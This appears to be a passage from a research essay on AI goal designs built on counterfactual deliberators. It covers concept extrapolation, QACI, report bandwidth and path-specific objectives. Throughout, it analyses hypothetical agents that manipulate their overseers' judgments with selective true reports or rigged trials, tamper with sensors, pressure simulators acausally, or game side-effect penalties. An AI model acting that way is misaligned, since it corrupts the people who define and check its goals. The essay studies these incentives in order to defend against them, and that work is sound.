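The agent can still do harm without affecting U if the deliberators wrote a bad rule. Suppose they had left out H and told the agent only to keep N low. Without manipulating anyone, it could then lock the drug away for ten years until there was enough for everyone. N would be zero because nobody would have jumped the queue, but everyone who was 55 or over in year 6 would have lost the whole benefit.

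### When "healthy" splits in two

Even a well-designed rule can fail if the actual world changes what its words refer to. Suppose that in the AI-free world body and memory usually fail together at about 65, so the deliberators never say whether "healthy" refers to one or both. By year 20, doctors in the actual world know that the drug preserves the body but not the memory, which still fails at 65. A dose gives a 30-year-old 35 extra years of physical fitness, but none with a clear memory. The rule works as before if "healthy" means physically fit, but if it also requires a clear memory, the drug is worthless and the agent should stop making it. The agent may therefore know everything about w and still be unable to tell what U(w) is.

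Stuart Armstrong calls this kind of failure model splintering. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an episode of the AI risk research podcast AXRP, he defines it as what happens when the features or concepts underlying a goal break down. Concept extrapolation is his term for extending a concept past that breakdown. Some concepts have one clear successor, as energy did when relativity replaced Newton's physics. Temperature has at least two: a quantity that physicists define from energy and entropy, and the feeling of being hot or cold. The ancient Greek element of fire has no real successor.

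People's values can break down in the same way. Armstrong's talk slides, *“Generalised” models*, give the example of a Croatian, communist, Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s, whose preferences were strong but underdefined. Within a few years Yugoslavia had broken up and Croatia was fighting for independence, so someone who had been loyal to both had to choose.

Extending U means finding a new function U* that agrees with the old one wherever the old concept still works:

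U*(w) = U(w) for every w in which body and memory fail together.

Counting years of bodily fitness meets this condition, and so does counting years with a clear memory or years with both. The condition rules out a lot, but it doesn't determine which of these three to use.

### Finding and choosing the possible meanings

Armstrong's team studied how an AI could find such candidates in a simple image task. Each training image shows two handwritten digits, one above the other, either both zeros or both ones. The top digit, the bottom digit and every stroke predict the label equally well. Later images without labels show which of these differences matter. If the AI sees many images with a zero above a one, it should consider "top digit" and "bottom digit" as possible meanings of the label. If it sees digits whose left and right halves don't match, it should consider other meanings.

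This helps with an insulated verdict, because the actual world can take the place of the unlabelled images. Clinics in year 20 are full of people with fit bodies and failing memories, so the agent can see that "healthy" has split into two meanings without telling the deliberators. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong says that getting the right meaning onto the list of candidates is most of the difficulty. But separating two digits is a very simple task, and an AI that can do it may still miss a distinction that matters to people.

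The agent then has to choose. Armstrong regards asking people as a stopgap for current systems, and asking is harder in an insulated design because the agent can't reach the deliberators, and asking the citizens would give it a reason to influence their answer. *Reward splintering for AI design* suggests using meta-preferences instead, which are preferences about how one's other preferences should develop, such as consistency, simplicity, respect for the individual and analogy with other values. The deliberators could include their own meta-preferences in the verdict. If they explained that healthy years matter because they let people run their own lives, the agent would have a reason to require a clear memory as well as a fit body.

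Where the meta-preferences are ambiguous too, the post recommends a conservative mix of all the candidates. One version adds up the logarithms of their scores. Suppose the agent's laboratories can add ten years in all, x of bodily fitness and 10 − x of clear memory. Someone who cares only about the body wants x to be 10, and someone who cares only about memory wants it to be 0. The mixture

log x + log(10 − x)

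is highest when x is 5. It never leaves either side with nothing, because a logarithm falls without limit as its argument approaches zero.

The conservative mix doesn't work when the candidates are opposites. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, imagines wanting a high bank balance. That wish could be extended to wanting a high balance forever, or to wanting a high balance until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and a low one after that. Once the blockchain reaches that length, no balance suits both. Armstrong replies that nothing in people's behaviour supports such a reversal, so the AI should ignore it, as scientists ignore the hypothesis that a law of nature will reverse tomorrow. He also calls the mix a placeholder rather than a full method.

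His reply deals with arbitrary reversals, but some opposed candidates have real support. Many people would count thirty years in a fit body without a memory as a benefit, and many others as a harm. If the agent has to decide whether to offer a second dose to people whose memory has already failed, no mixture will satisfy both groups.

The agent also has some control over which concepts split, because its own inventions split them. Suppose it scores 4 while "healthy" has a single meaning. A new drug could change its score to 10 if "healthy" means bodily fitness and 2 if it means fitness with a clear memory. If the agent averages the two, its score rises to 6, so it gains by splitting the concept. Using the lowest score instead would remove this incentive, because adding a meaning can never raise the minimum. But the strictest meaning of each word would then always determine the score.

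Armstrong says that no theory shows concept extrapolation must succeed or must fail, and he thinks experiments will settle more than proofs. One of his favourite successes is the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which is a good precedent for taking a moral concept far beyond its original intent. But that extension took well over a century, and people who lived with the results argued about it throughout. An agent applying a fixed verdict would have to make similar extensions without a long debate among the people affected.

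### Showing Cindy a whole world

The deliberators could avoid some of these difficulties if they saw the world before they wrote the rule. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* proposes something close to this. In QACI, the agent's goal depends on what Cindy would have answered on one past day if her question file had contained different text. In the paper's version, that text describes a possible world and an action the agent might take in it.

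For every hypothesis w about the world and every action a, the agent considers a day on which Cindy receives w and a. Her answer is a function, which the scheme evaluates to get a number. There are also many possible ways, c, of locating Cindy's file in w and replacing its contents. In simplified form, the action's score is

Score(a) = Σ P(w) · K(c) · clip(f(w, a, c)),

where the sum runs over all w and c. P gives more weight to simpler worlds, and K to simpler ways of locating the file. The number from Cindy's function is f, and "clip" cuts it to a fixed range.

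Clipping limits the damage when c picks out something other than Cindy. Suppose faulty locations have a millionth of the total weight and return a trillion. Without clipping, they would add a million to the score and dominate it. With a limit of 1, they add only a millionth. But clipping doesn't help if most locations return nonsense, and the sketch offers only the hope that the ones that work outweigh the rest.

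Cindy may also find it hard to put a number on a single action. The sketch suggests showing her two actions and asking which she prefers, then asking again with the order reversed. If she prefers the same action both times, the agent has some evidence that this action is better.

QACI's supporters think this approach has an advantage over goals written in ordinary concepts. According to *Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change*, about the organization behind QACI, it is harder to define "diamond" in a way that survives new physics than to locate a piece of data with a causal link to a person. The designers therefore never have to define "healthy", but leaving that to Cindy gives her all the power over the goal. Her concepts can still become ambiguous, but she can at least look at a world in which fit bodies and clear memories no longer go together before she says what to do there.

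### A description and a report

If the agent wrote a report, it could choose what to mention and how to word it. In the sketch, however, the sum covers every hypothesis and the designers fix the description's format in advance, so an agent that wanted to favour the young could not leave out the 60-year-olds.

The main difficulty is size. Each hypothesis in the sketch is a computer program that generates a world. The program might be short, but Cindy would have to run it through billions of years of simulated history to find her own country. A description she could read would be far too long. At a thousand letters for each of 50 million people, it would take up 50 gigabytes, fifty times the size of her file. In the sketch, the file has some large but fixed length, and longer messages may not work.

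Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, take the description out of the file. Cindy receives only a short request for a good way to score the agent's actions, and she answers with a piece of mathematics. This mathematics takes as input the world hypothesis, her location in that world and two sets of observations, one from before the random file existed and one from after. These inputs don't have to fit in the file. The mathematics can also generate questions for other Cindys, but each question does have to fit, so if she wants another Cindy to look at the actual world, she must write a program that summarizes it. Cindy chooses the summary, not the agent, but she may choose badly.

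The agent can still affect what the summary contains. Suppose Cindy's program collects newspapers from year 20, and by then the agent writes most of them. The Cindy who reads them will be reading the agent's work. Let J(w) be the standard she adopts after learning about w. The agent's score is then

U(w) = J(w)(w),

the grade that this standard gives to w itself. On paper, insulation still holds, because U as a whole is a fixed function that the agent can't change. But the agent can fill w with persuasive material, and so affect which standard Cindy uses. A rule written before anyone sees w doesn't have this weakness, since J is then the same for every world. It has the other one, of being blind to concepts that split later.

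Cindy could reduce the risk by having her program ignore newspapers and measure things that are hard to fake, such as how many people are alive and how far they can walk. That would partly work for the longevity drug, but it would work less well for questions about what people in the actual world want, since the program would have to rely on what they say and do.

### Rules that defer to the citizens

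The deliberators might decide that some questions are not theirs to answer. People born after the snapshot have no counterparts in the AI-free world, and only the citizens know what it is like to live with the drug. A rule can therefore leave part of the judgment to them. Let F(w) be the grade from the deliberators' own standard, between 0 and 1, and let A(w) be the share of citizens who approve of the agent's work in year 30. If λ is the weight on their approval,

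U(w) = (1 − λ) · F(w) + λ · A(w).

The deliberators have fixed this function, and the agent can't change it. But U now depends partly on the citizens' opinions, so the agent can raise U by changing their minds. Suppose honest work gives F = 0.8 and A = 0.6, while a persuasive campaign lowers F to 0.7 and raises A to 0.95. The campaign adds 0.35λ to U and subtracts 0.1(1 − λ), so it raises U overall whenever λ is above about 0.22. With a smaller λ, manipulation would lower U in this example, but the citizens would also have less say.

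The rule could exclude opinions that the agent produced by manipulation, and could penalize the manipulation itself, but it would then need a definition of manipulation. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong describes a similar difficulty with clickbait. Whether an article attracts attention can be seen from people's behaviour, but whether the attention is good for them is a value judgment. A programmer who treats list-style articles as likely clickbait writes a value judgment into the program, perhaps without noticing. A definition of manipulation would contain many such judgments. The definition could also splinter, meaning that it would no longer clearly apply, for instance if by year 20 most citizens got all their news and advice from the agent and nobody could say what their opinions would have been otherwise.

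A safer way to defer is to reward the agent for carrying out the citizens' choice, not for winning their approval. Suppose the rule lets them vote for either a lottery or a list ordered by date of birth, and gives the agent the same score for running either one well. The agent then has no reason to prefer either outcome, unless one system is easier to run. This works for choices that the deliberators can foresee and whose options they find equally acceptable. It is harder to apply to an open question, such as whether the agent should keep working on longevity.

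Citizens might also judge the past unfairly even if no one manipulates them. Most people born after year 6 would not exist if the agent had handled the drug differently, since their parents would have had other children. When someone asks them in year 30 whether the agent should have done so, they may be reluctant to say yes.

### Deliberators who simulate the agent

The deliberators could test a rule before returning it, but only with a computer like the unlimited one in Christiano's process. They could simulate worlds like the actual one, put the agent in them and watch what it does under each version of U. They would probably discover that a rule without H leads the agent to lock the drug away.

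Commenters on the LessWrong post that announced his proposal discussed whether this was wise. One wanted the process to take no input and compared this to the reverse of keeping a dangerous AI in a box, because the people inside the agent's goal would be keeping the agent out. Running the agent inside the process would be as unsafe as running any other untrustworthy AI.

Another participant answered that once the people inside were powerful enough, they would let the agent in to control it. A function that refers to the agent would have the same effect. Someone also asked what difference it made whether the people returned a function for the agent to maximize or ran the function themselves and returned the number. Either way, the number depends on what the agent does.

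The commenter who wanted no input then distinguished the number from the people who prepare its definition. The agent is supposed to control the number, since that is what maximizing it means, but it must not control the people. Someone replied that this was a safety heuristic rather than a fundamental limit. The people inside might find it useful to simulate part of the agent, or to reason about how it would respond to different definitions, once they understood enough theory to do so safely.

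I don't expect the discussion to settle the matter in general, but the order of events matters in practice. Deliberators who agree on what they value before they run any simulation can use what they see to find faults in the wording of the rule. If they are still deciding what they value, the simulated agent may persuade them, and nobody could tell from the mathematics of U that it had.

No signal from the actual agent reaches the deliberators, so it cannot affect them causally. But it runs the same program as the agent they simulate, so the two make the same choices, and an agent that knows this can choose with the deliberators in mind. It might behave badly under every demanding rule, hoping that they would see this in their simulation and write an easier one. Researchers say that an agent that takes such links into account has a logical decision theory. The same kind of link could let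 a distant stranger blackmail the agent. A commenter under *An argument against indirect normativity* replies that remote blackmail threatens any AI with a logical decision theory, whether or not people defined its goal indirectly, unless its designers prepared for it. The commenter adds that even an AI that considers only causal effects is vulnerable to others who can credibly commit themselves in advance. The danger therefore also exists without conditional verdicts, and the deliberators can avoid the part that comes from simulating the agent by not simulating it.

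## Sending the deliberators news of the actual world

A rule written in year 0 can't settle what "healthy" means once bodies outlast memories, because its makers never saw that happen. The deliberators could settle it if they knew what had happened. No message can physically reach a hypothetical world, so the designers would have to write the news into the definition of the agent's goal. The goal might be whatever the deliberators would conclude if a report on the actual country appeared on their desks every year.

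Let r(h) be the report that describes the actual history h. The verdict is now

V = D(s, h′, r(h)).

The agent's actions are part of h, so they can change the verdict again. Suppose the agent sends the first doses of the longevity drug to 20-year-olds. Some 60-year-olds then lose the whole benefit, and the report for year 8 gives their number. After reading it, the deliberators revise their ranking, which lowers the most the agent can score for an early dose from 45 to 40. By the directed-path test for causal diagrams, the agent may now have an incentive to control anything the report covers. A report can create this incentive because it reaches the deliberators while they are still choosing their standard. A conditional verdict written in advance avoids the problem.

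The actual citizens wanted the revision in this example, but the channel that lets it through also gives the agent a reason to prevent it.

### Why true reports are not enough

Having a separate, reliable system write the reports would stop the agent from lying, but it would not remove the agent's influence. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows why, using the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. Both start out thinking the defendant is 30% likely to be guilty. The prosecutor must report the full outcome of the investigation, but decides which witnesses to question and which tests to run.

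An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to a conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor does better with one that incriminates every guilty defendant and also three-sevenths of the innocent ones. It produces an incriminating result with probability

0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6.

Half of the defendants the investigation incriminates are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants without making any mistake in her reasoning, even though she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

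An agent that runs a country's medical research is in a similar position to the prosecutor. Suppose the deliberators think there is a 30% chance that the drug does nothing for people over 55, and would keep the old ranking if that chance reached 50%. With a thorough trial, they keep the old ranking 30% of the time, and an early dose scores 0.3 × 45 + 0.7 × 40 = 41.5 on average. But the agent could run a trial so short that it misses the benefit in three-sevenths of the cases where there is one. The deliberators then keep the old ranking 60% of the time, and the average rises to 43, even though every report is true and the deliberators know how the trial works. Alonso and Câmara's *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* describes persuasion through the choice of experiments as pervasive in economics and politics, and includes drug companies among its examples.

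This trick works because the judge's decision switches at 50%. Her belief after any investigation must on average equal her belief beforehand, so the prosecutor would gain nothing if her response were proportional to her belief. The deliberators could use this fact by blending the two rankings. If p is their probability that the drug does nothing after 55, a dose would score 40 + 5p. Since p averages 0.3 under any trial, the score averages 41.5, and the agent has no reason to prefer a misleading trial.

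Blending doesn't help if the agent can change the facts. The prosecutor can't make the defendant guilty, but the agent could manufacture a version of the drug that does nothing for people over 55. A thorough and honest trial would always find this, and each early dose would score 45. The agent would lose whatever it could have scored by treating older people later, but its total could still be higher if early doses make up most of it.

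### Facts that the agent shapes

Not all news gives the agent an incentive. Some facts were already fixed before the launch, such as the ages of the citizens in year 0. Others come later but are beyond the agent's control, such as an earthquake. The rest are facts that the agent shapes, such as the length of the shortage. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the parts of the report that cover these three classes, the verdict is

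V = D(s, h′, r₁, r₂, r₃),

and the agent's policy affects it only through r₃.

The unriggability condition from reward learning gives an exact test for the boundary. For a single event, Armstrong and O'Rourke take it to mean that the event's probability, given what the agent has observed so far, doesn't depend on the agent's policy. This allows some accidental influence. Building a factory may change the date of a storm decades later, but if the agent can't predict how, it has no reason to build the factory to influence the weather report.

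Designers have to apply this test to the statements in a report, not to the facts behind them. Human biology determined long before year 0 whether a given molecule would work after 55, but the statement that a trial found no benefit depends on which trial the agent ran, so it belongs in r₃. An earthquake itself does not belong in r₃, but its death toll does if the agent has been strengthening buildings.

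The deliberators have little use for the news that is safe to send. They start from the snapshot, so they already have most of the facts from before year 0, except those that nobody had discovered. News of an earthquake might help them plan for disasters, but not decide who should get the drug. For that they need to know that the drug exists, how long the shortage will last, what happened to the people who waited, whether memory lasts as long as the body, and what the citizens think of all this. The agent's work affects all of these. Most questions that matter will likewise depend on things the agent has affected, because its effects are the main reason the deliberators' knowledge goes out of date.

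A related design runs into the same difficulty. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, discusses an AI that learns by predicting people's judgments. People may see the question, but the AI's answers must have no causal influence on their judgments, so that it can't make its own predictions come true. This works well when the question comes from a source other than the AI, but in the drug example, the agent's own research raised the question of who should get the first doses.

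### Choosing among 1,024 reports

If the agent can influence the news, designers can at least limit its length. A report of k bits can take at most 2^k forms. Since the snapshot and the rest of the counterfactual history are fixed, the report can lead to at most 2^k verdicts. With 10 bits, the agent has at most 1,024 verdicts to choose from, however intelligent it is.

The agent's gain depends on how far apart those verdicts are. Suppose each possible report would raise or lower the agent's score by an amount drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The deliberators' reaction to each report is fixed, so the randomness represents the designers' ignorance of it. Suppose also that the agent predicts every reaction perfectly and can freely bring about the facts for any report. It then gets the best of 1,024 draws, which on average is about 3.2 standard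 deviations above the mean. If σ were one point a dose, the agent would gain about 3.2 points a dose, roughly twice as much as it gained by running a misleading trial instead of a thorough one.

| Length of report | Possible reports | Average gain from the best one | Upper limit on the average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2 | 0.6σ | 1.2σ |
| 5 bits | 32 | 2.1σ | 2.6σ |
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 3.2σ | 3.7σ |
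| 20 bits | 1,048,576 | 4.9σ | 5.3σ |

The upper limit comes from statistics. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, study researchers who look at their data before deciding which result to report, and so tend to pick one that chance has exaggerated. They prove that the average exaggeration is at most σ√(2I), where I measures how strongly the choice depends on the noise in the results. A choice among 2^k reports can't make I larger than k ln 2, so the agent's average gain is at most

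σ√(2k ln 2) ≈ 1.18σ√k.

This limit holds even if the effects of different reports are correlated, provided extreme effects are no more common than in a normal distribution. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) reviews several results showing that limiting the information an earlier step reveals also limits the bias it can introduce later. The limit on the agent's gain grows only with the square root of the report's length, so cutting a report from 20 bits to 10 halves the information but removes only about a third of that gain.

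The figure of 3.2 is too high if many reports lead to much the same verdict, if the facts the agent would need are hard to bring about, or if the agent predicts the deliberators' reactions badly. If its predictions correlate at 0.5 with their real reactions, its gain falls by half, to 1.6σ.

In other cases the figure is too low. Perhaps one report in a thousand would alarm the deliberators so much that they would abandon their ranking and return a goal that almost anything satisfies. Under a normal distribution, an effect of that size is practically impossible. Short reports can also have large effects if they point to something longer. Ten bits are enough to direct the deliberators to one of 1,024 books that exist in both worlds, and a book may change their minds far more than a single number would. If the agent influences when a report arrives, the date carries information too.

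Repeated reports also add up, so ten bits a year for thirty years makes 300 bits, for which the limit is about 20σ. Armstrong warns that the problem is worse when an agent updates its values while it works, because its current values then guide the actions that shape its later ones. This would apply to an agent that received a new verdict every year.

### Restricting what the deliberators read

Designers could limit the reports to a fixed list. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose this in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) for an oracle, an AI that acts only by answering questions. They assume it would try to talk its users into releasing it. Their low-bandwidth oracle can only pick from a list of answers that people believe are safe. A list also removes the choice of wording, and *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that an oracle with enough freedom in its wording may turn a prediction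 into a self-fulfilling prophecy.

A list for the deliberators might contain 32 possible lengths for a shortage, so identifying the actual length would take five bits. That would be enough to apply their principle about people who lose the whole benefit by waiting. The agent could still lengthen or shorten the actual shortage to get the verdict it prefers, but it would have only 32 lengths to choose from. The loss of relevance is more serious, because somebody has to write the list before the launch and nobody would think to include an entry for fit bodies with failing memories.

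Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against joining short answers. Suppose people trust any message of up to five bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They might ask two oracles for five bits each. Unless they can check the first half before they ask for the second, the two oracles could cooperate on a ten-bit message that isn't safe. The paper therefore requires that an oracle maximize only the reward for its next answer. The agent in the AI-free proposal can't work that way because its score depends on all of history, so it can plan thirty yearly reports of five bits as a single report of 150 bits.

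Letting the deliberators choose the questions would remove the prosecutor's advantage. They would ask for the thorough trial, and the old ranking would survive 30% of the time, not 60%. The agent can't influence their first question, because they choose it before receiving any news, but it can predict the question and arrange a favourable answer. If it knows they will ask how many people over 60 are in good health, it may look after the over-60s and neglect whatever they don't ask about. It can influence their later questions, because those depend on the earlier answers. The deliberators would also have trouble knowing what to ask, since people without a longevity drug have no reason to ask about the queue for one. They could ask something general, such as what has changed most since year 0, but whoever wrote the answer would decide what counts as a change.

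Instruments that the agent doesn't control would protect against forgery, but it is hard to be sure that any instrument is out of a powerful agent's reach. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that plans for a future that looks good on camera, and could get one by tampering with the cameras. Alex Turner made a similar objection to the design that Wei Dai discusses, in which an automated system compares the AI's prediction with people's independent judgment. The comparison happens in a physical machine, which the AI might find a way to affect. Wei Dai suggested that the risk was still much smaller than without the precaution, but came to accept that the AI might try to change the judgment itself. People might also interfere. For example, a government that wanted the drug for its own supporters could falsify the figures that reach the deliberators.

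Even perfect instruments would leave most of the agent's influence in place, because they would accurately measure facts that the agent has shaped. A tamper-proof thermometer still shows a higher temperature if the agent turns on a heater. Like Cindy's hard-to-fake measurements, instruments would also reveal little about what people want.

The value of a delay depends on whether it comes before or after the deliberators read a report. If each report arrived ten years late, news of the shortage in year 6 would reach them in year 16, just as supply caught up and too late to help allocate the first doses. The agent would still gain from influencing the news, except for events too recent to reach the deliberators before they finish. A waiting period between reading the report and deciding would do much less harm, because nobody has to run the deliberation. In year 6, the agent can estimate what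 the deliberators would conclude after thinking about that year's report for another five years. First impressions would have time to wear off, but the facts in the report would be just as selective, and the deliberators would be five years further removed from the citizens.

Separate groups could also deliberate on different reports. One group might get no news, another figures on supply, and a third letters from patients. If they all reached the same verdict, the news would have made no difference, and the verdict would be as safe as an insulated one. If they disagreed, the designers could not easily tell whether the news had misled a group or informed it. In the drug example, the group without news keeps the old ranking, so requiring unanimity would block the revision.

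Averaging the verdicts of several groups does not help much either if the agent can arrange the facts in each group's report separately. With four groups and a 10-bit report for each, the agent picks the best of 1,024 possible reports for every group and still gains 3.2σ on average. If all four groups read the same report and react to it independently, averaging halves the standard deviation, so the agent gains only 1.6σ. Groups with different backgrounds who read the same news therefore protect better than similar groups who read different news, provided they don't share a weakness the agent can exploit.

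### How well current AI persuades people

All of these estimates depend on σ, which reflects how easily a report can sway the deliberators. No experiment has tested people who deliberate for years on news from another world, but several have measured how much AI can shift people's views in a single conversation.

The largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders is by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint from June 2026 that they later revised. It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, not counting the persuaders. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The table shows how much more each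 group of human persuaders shifted people's ratings than a chat about a neutral topic did, and how much more the AI systems shifted them than that group did.

| Persuaders | Number | Shift in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
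| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, and AI increased donations by more than three times as much as canvassers from a fundraising firm did.

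Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This somewhat supports keeping reports short, although the restricted AI was still as persuasive as those debaters. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt that a persuader had made things up was almost uncorrelated with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

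When the researchers asked 2,782 participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A waiting period might therefore remove much of a report's persuasive force. But participants may have forgotten the arguments, whereas the deliberators could reread their report.

In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI argued against conspiracy theories that participants believed. It lost much of its effect when it could not use evidence and reasoned counterarguments. Roughly halving the length of its replies or telling participants that it would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. The deliberators would know that the agent had a stake in the news they received, but the finding about warnings suggests that a warning alone would not protect them much.

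In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and had an AI argue for or against it. When GPT-4o argued for the theory, it raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale, or by 4.6 points when instructed to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The effect fell partly because the AI sometimes stopped arguing for the theory. When it kept arguing, it retained 64% of the original effect, though fact-checks rated only 6% of its claims as false. An AI can still mislead with true statements, for example by presenting suggestive facts without their context, so requiring each statement to be true reduces misleading persuasion but does not eliminate it. In an earlier experiment with a less restricted AI, corrections more than reversed the effect, but they came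 from a second AI that had information about which claims were false. The deliberators have no such second source unless the designers provide one.

The deliberators also have no way to learn from their mistakes, because they never see what their verdict does in the actual world. In the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed some of them with an AI and could change their answers. When they found out after each conversation whether they were right, they followed a helpful AI 67% of the time and one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the AI that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time.

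Other results from these experiments are more encouraging for deliberation. A conversation swayed people much more than a one-line hint did, and the deliberators would get a written report, with no replies to their objections. People who enjoy thinking hard resisted persuasion best. The participants were students and paid volunteers who gave each question a few minutes, whereas a society with thirty years could check arguments for errors, look for missing context and wait for enthusiasm to fade. However, the agent would presumably be far more capable than the models in these studies, and it could choose which facts to include as well as how to word them.

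Long reflection should therefore reduce the kind of influence these experiments measured, perhaps by a lot. It would do less to reduce the kind Kamenica and Gentzkow describe, because their judge already reasons perfectly. If the deliberators thought for thirty years about the result of the agent's short trial, they would understand exactly how it could have missed a benefit, but without other evidence they would still put the chance that the drug does nothing after 55 at 50%.

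## Partial separation and repeated restarts from the present

News from the actual world makes a verdict more relevant, but it also gives the agent a way to influence that verdict. Some designs accept limited influence in return for relevance, either by insulating only the parts of the world that are easiest to manipulate or by repeatedly restarting the counterfactual world from the present. Restarting blocks new influence but keeps whatever influence the agent has already had.

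### Insulating only the delicate state

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) divides the world into delicate and robust state. Delicate state is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate on purpose. A person's political beliefs might be delicate because it may be unethical for designers to rank them. An asset's price might be delicate because deliberately influencing it could be illegal. In the country with the longevity drug, the citizens' opinions would be delicate state, while the factories, the stock of doses and people's health would be robust state.

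The agent judges each action by what it would achieve if it had no effect on the delicate state. Let a be the action and ā a default action, such as doing nothing. Let Z(ā) be the course the delicate state would take after the default action. Let S(a, Z(ā)) be the course the robust state would take after action a if the delicate state followed Z(ā). The score is

Score(a) = E[U(S(a, Z(ā)), Z(ā))],

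where U adds up the rewards and E is the average over everything the agent is unsure of. Z(ā) is the same whichever action the agent considers, so the agent can't raise its score by changing the delicate state. Farquhar and colleagues call this a path-specific objective, because it counts only the effects that reach the reward along paths that avoid the delicate state. Counterfactual reward functions are a special case in which the reward function itself is the delicate state.

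In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1. The short way would earn 10, but a person is standing on the path, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The path-specific agent evaluates the short way as if the person were still on the path, finds that it earns nothing, and goes the long way. But if the person has already fallen in, the agent takes that as given and goes the short way. It starts a new counterfactual from the present at every decision, whereas an AI-free world separates from the actual one once and is never updated to match it.

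Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on simulated recommender systems, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Users who clicked on an article came back more often, and all users became slightly more interested in the topics they saw. Each run lasted 2,000 steps, and every 10 steps, copies of the best-scoring systems replaced the worst. Ordinary scoring therefore favoured systems that made their users more predictable. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as robust, assuming that a system may build loyalty by giving good service.

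They estimated the default preferences by holding them at their starting values, by letting each user's favourite topic grow slightly more popular at each step, or by simulating what users would have come to like after random recommendations. Over 100 repetitions, all three methods reduced the drift in preferences by similar amounts, with random recommendations reducing it marginally more. The systems remained about as accurate, loyalty grew as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

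Preferences still drifted, even when the recommendations were completely random, because users came to like whatever they saw. An accurate system shows people the same topics over and over, so it changes their preferences faster, even if it gains nothing by doing so.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore add the condition that a delicate state be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which comes apart easily when pressed in the right places but survives fumbling, or even use as a mallet. One example of unwanted behaviour is enough to show that a state is unstable, but nobody knows how to prove stability. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves and many influences pull them in different directions. This is less reassuring if one agent supplies most of the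 news. The longevity drug would also change what people think about work, inheritance and old age without any attempt to persuade them.

### A score made from two worlds

A path-specific score combines the robust state that would follow from one action with the delicate state that would follow from another, and these states are sometimes incompatible.

Suppose the agent is considering giving all of next year's million doses to 20-year-olds. Older people would be furious, nurses would strike in sympathy, and 400,000 doses would expire. The anger is part of the delicate state, and it wouldn't arise under the default action of pausing the programme, so the agent scores its plan as if the country would use all million doses. The agent may predict the strike, but the formula leaves out every effect that runs through people's opinions, because counting them would give the agent a reason to manipulate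 those opinions. A year later, the agent starts from a country in which the strike has happened, and can plan around it.

With a longer plan, the agent can also end up judging outcomes by wishes people no longer have. Someone who takes the drug at 45 stays healthy until 85. If the agent designs a pension scheme in year 6, it will predict that many 65-year-olds in year 26 will be fit. But it will score the scheme by the wishes people would have had without the drug, when they would have expected their health to fail at 65. It may then spend heavily on early pensions for people who would rather keep working. Starting afresh at every decision limits this problem, because people's actual and hypothetical wishes can diverge only over the period the agent is planning for, but it helps little with pensions because they have to be planned decades ahead.

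### Starting the deliberation again

Designers could restart the whole deliberation in the same way. At time t, the deliberators would be the people alive at that moment, in a world where the agent does nothing from then on. If s(t) is the actual state at time t and h′(t) is the history that would follow without the agent, the verdict is

V(t) = D(s(t), h′(t)).

As with any snapshot taken after the launch, V(t) is safe from what the agent does later but not from what it did before.

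A similar choice arises in research on side effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, study agents that lose reward for disturbing their surroundings. At each step the agent receives

r − β · d(s, s′),

where r is the reward for its task, d measures how far the actual state s has departed from a baseline state s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. How the agent behaves depends heavily on the baseline.

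If the baseline is the agent's starting state, the agent may try to stop other people from changing anything. In one experiment, a conveyor belt in a simulated restaurant carried a sushi dish towards a hungry customer. With two of the three distance measures, the agent took the dish off the belt, because eating it can't be undone.

If the baseline is instead what would have happened had the agent never acted, the customer eats the dish in both worlds, so the agent leaves it alone. But this baseline causes another problem if the belt carries a vase that will break at the end. The agent earns a reward for rescuing the vase, then under many versions of the penalty puts it back on the belt to break, because the vase is broken in the baseline.

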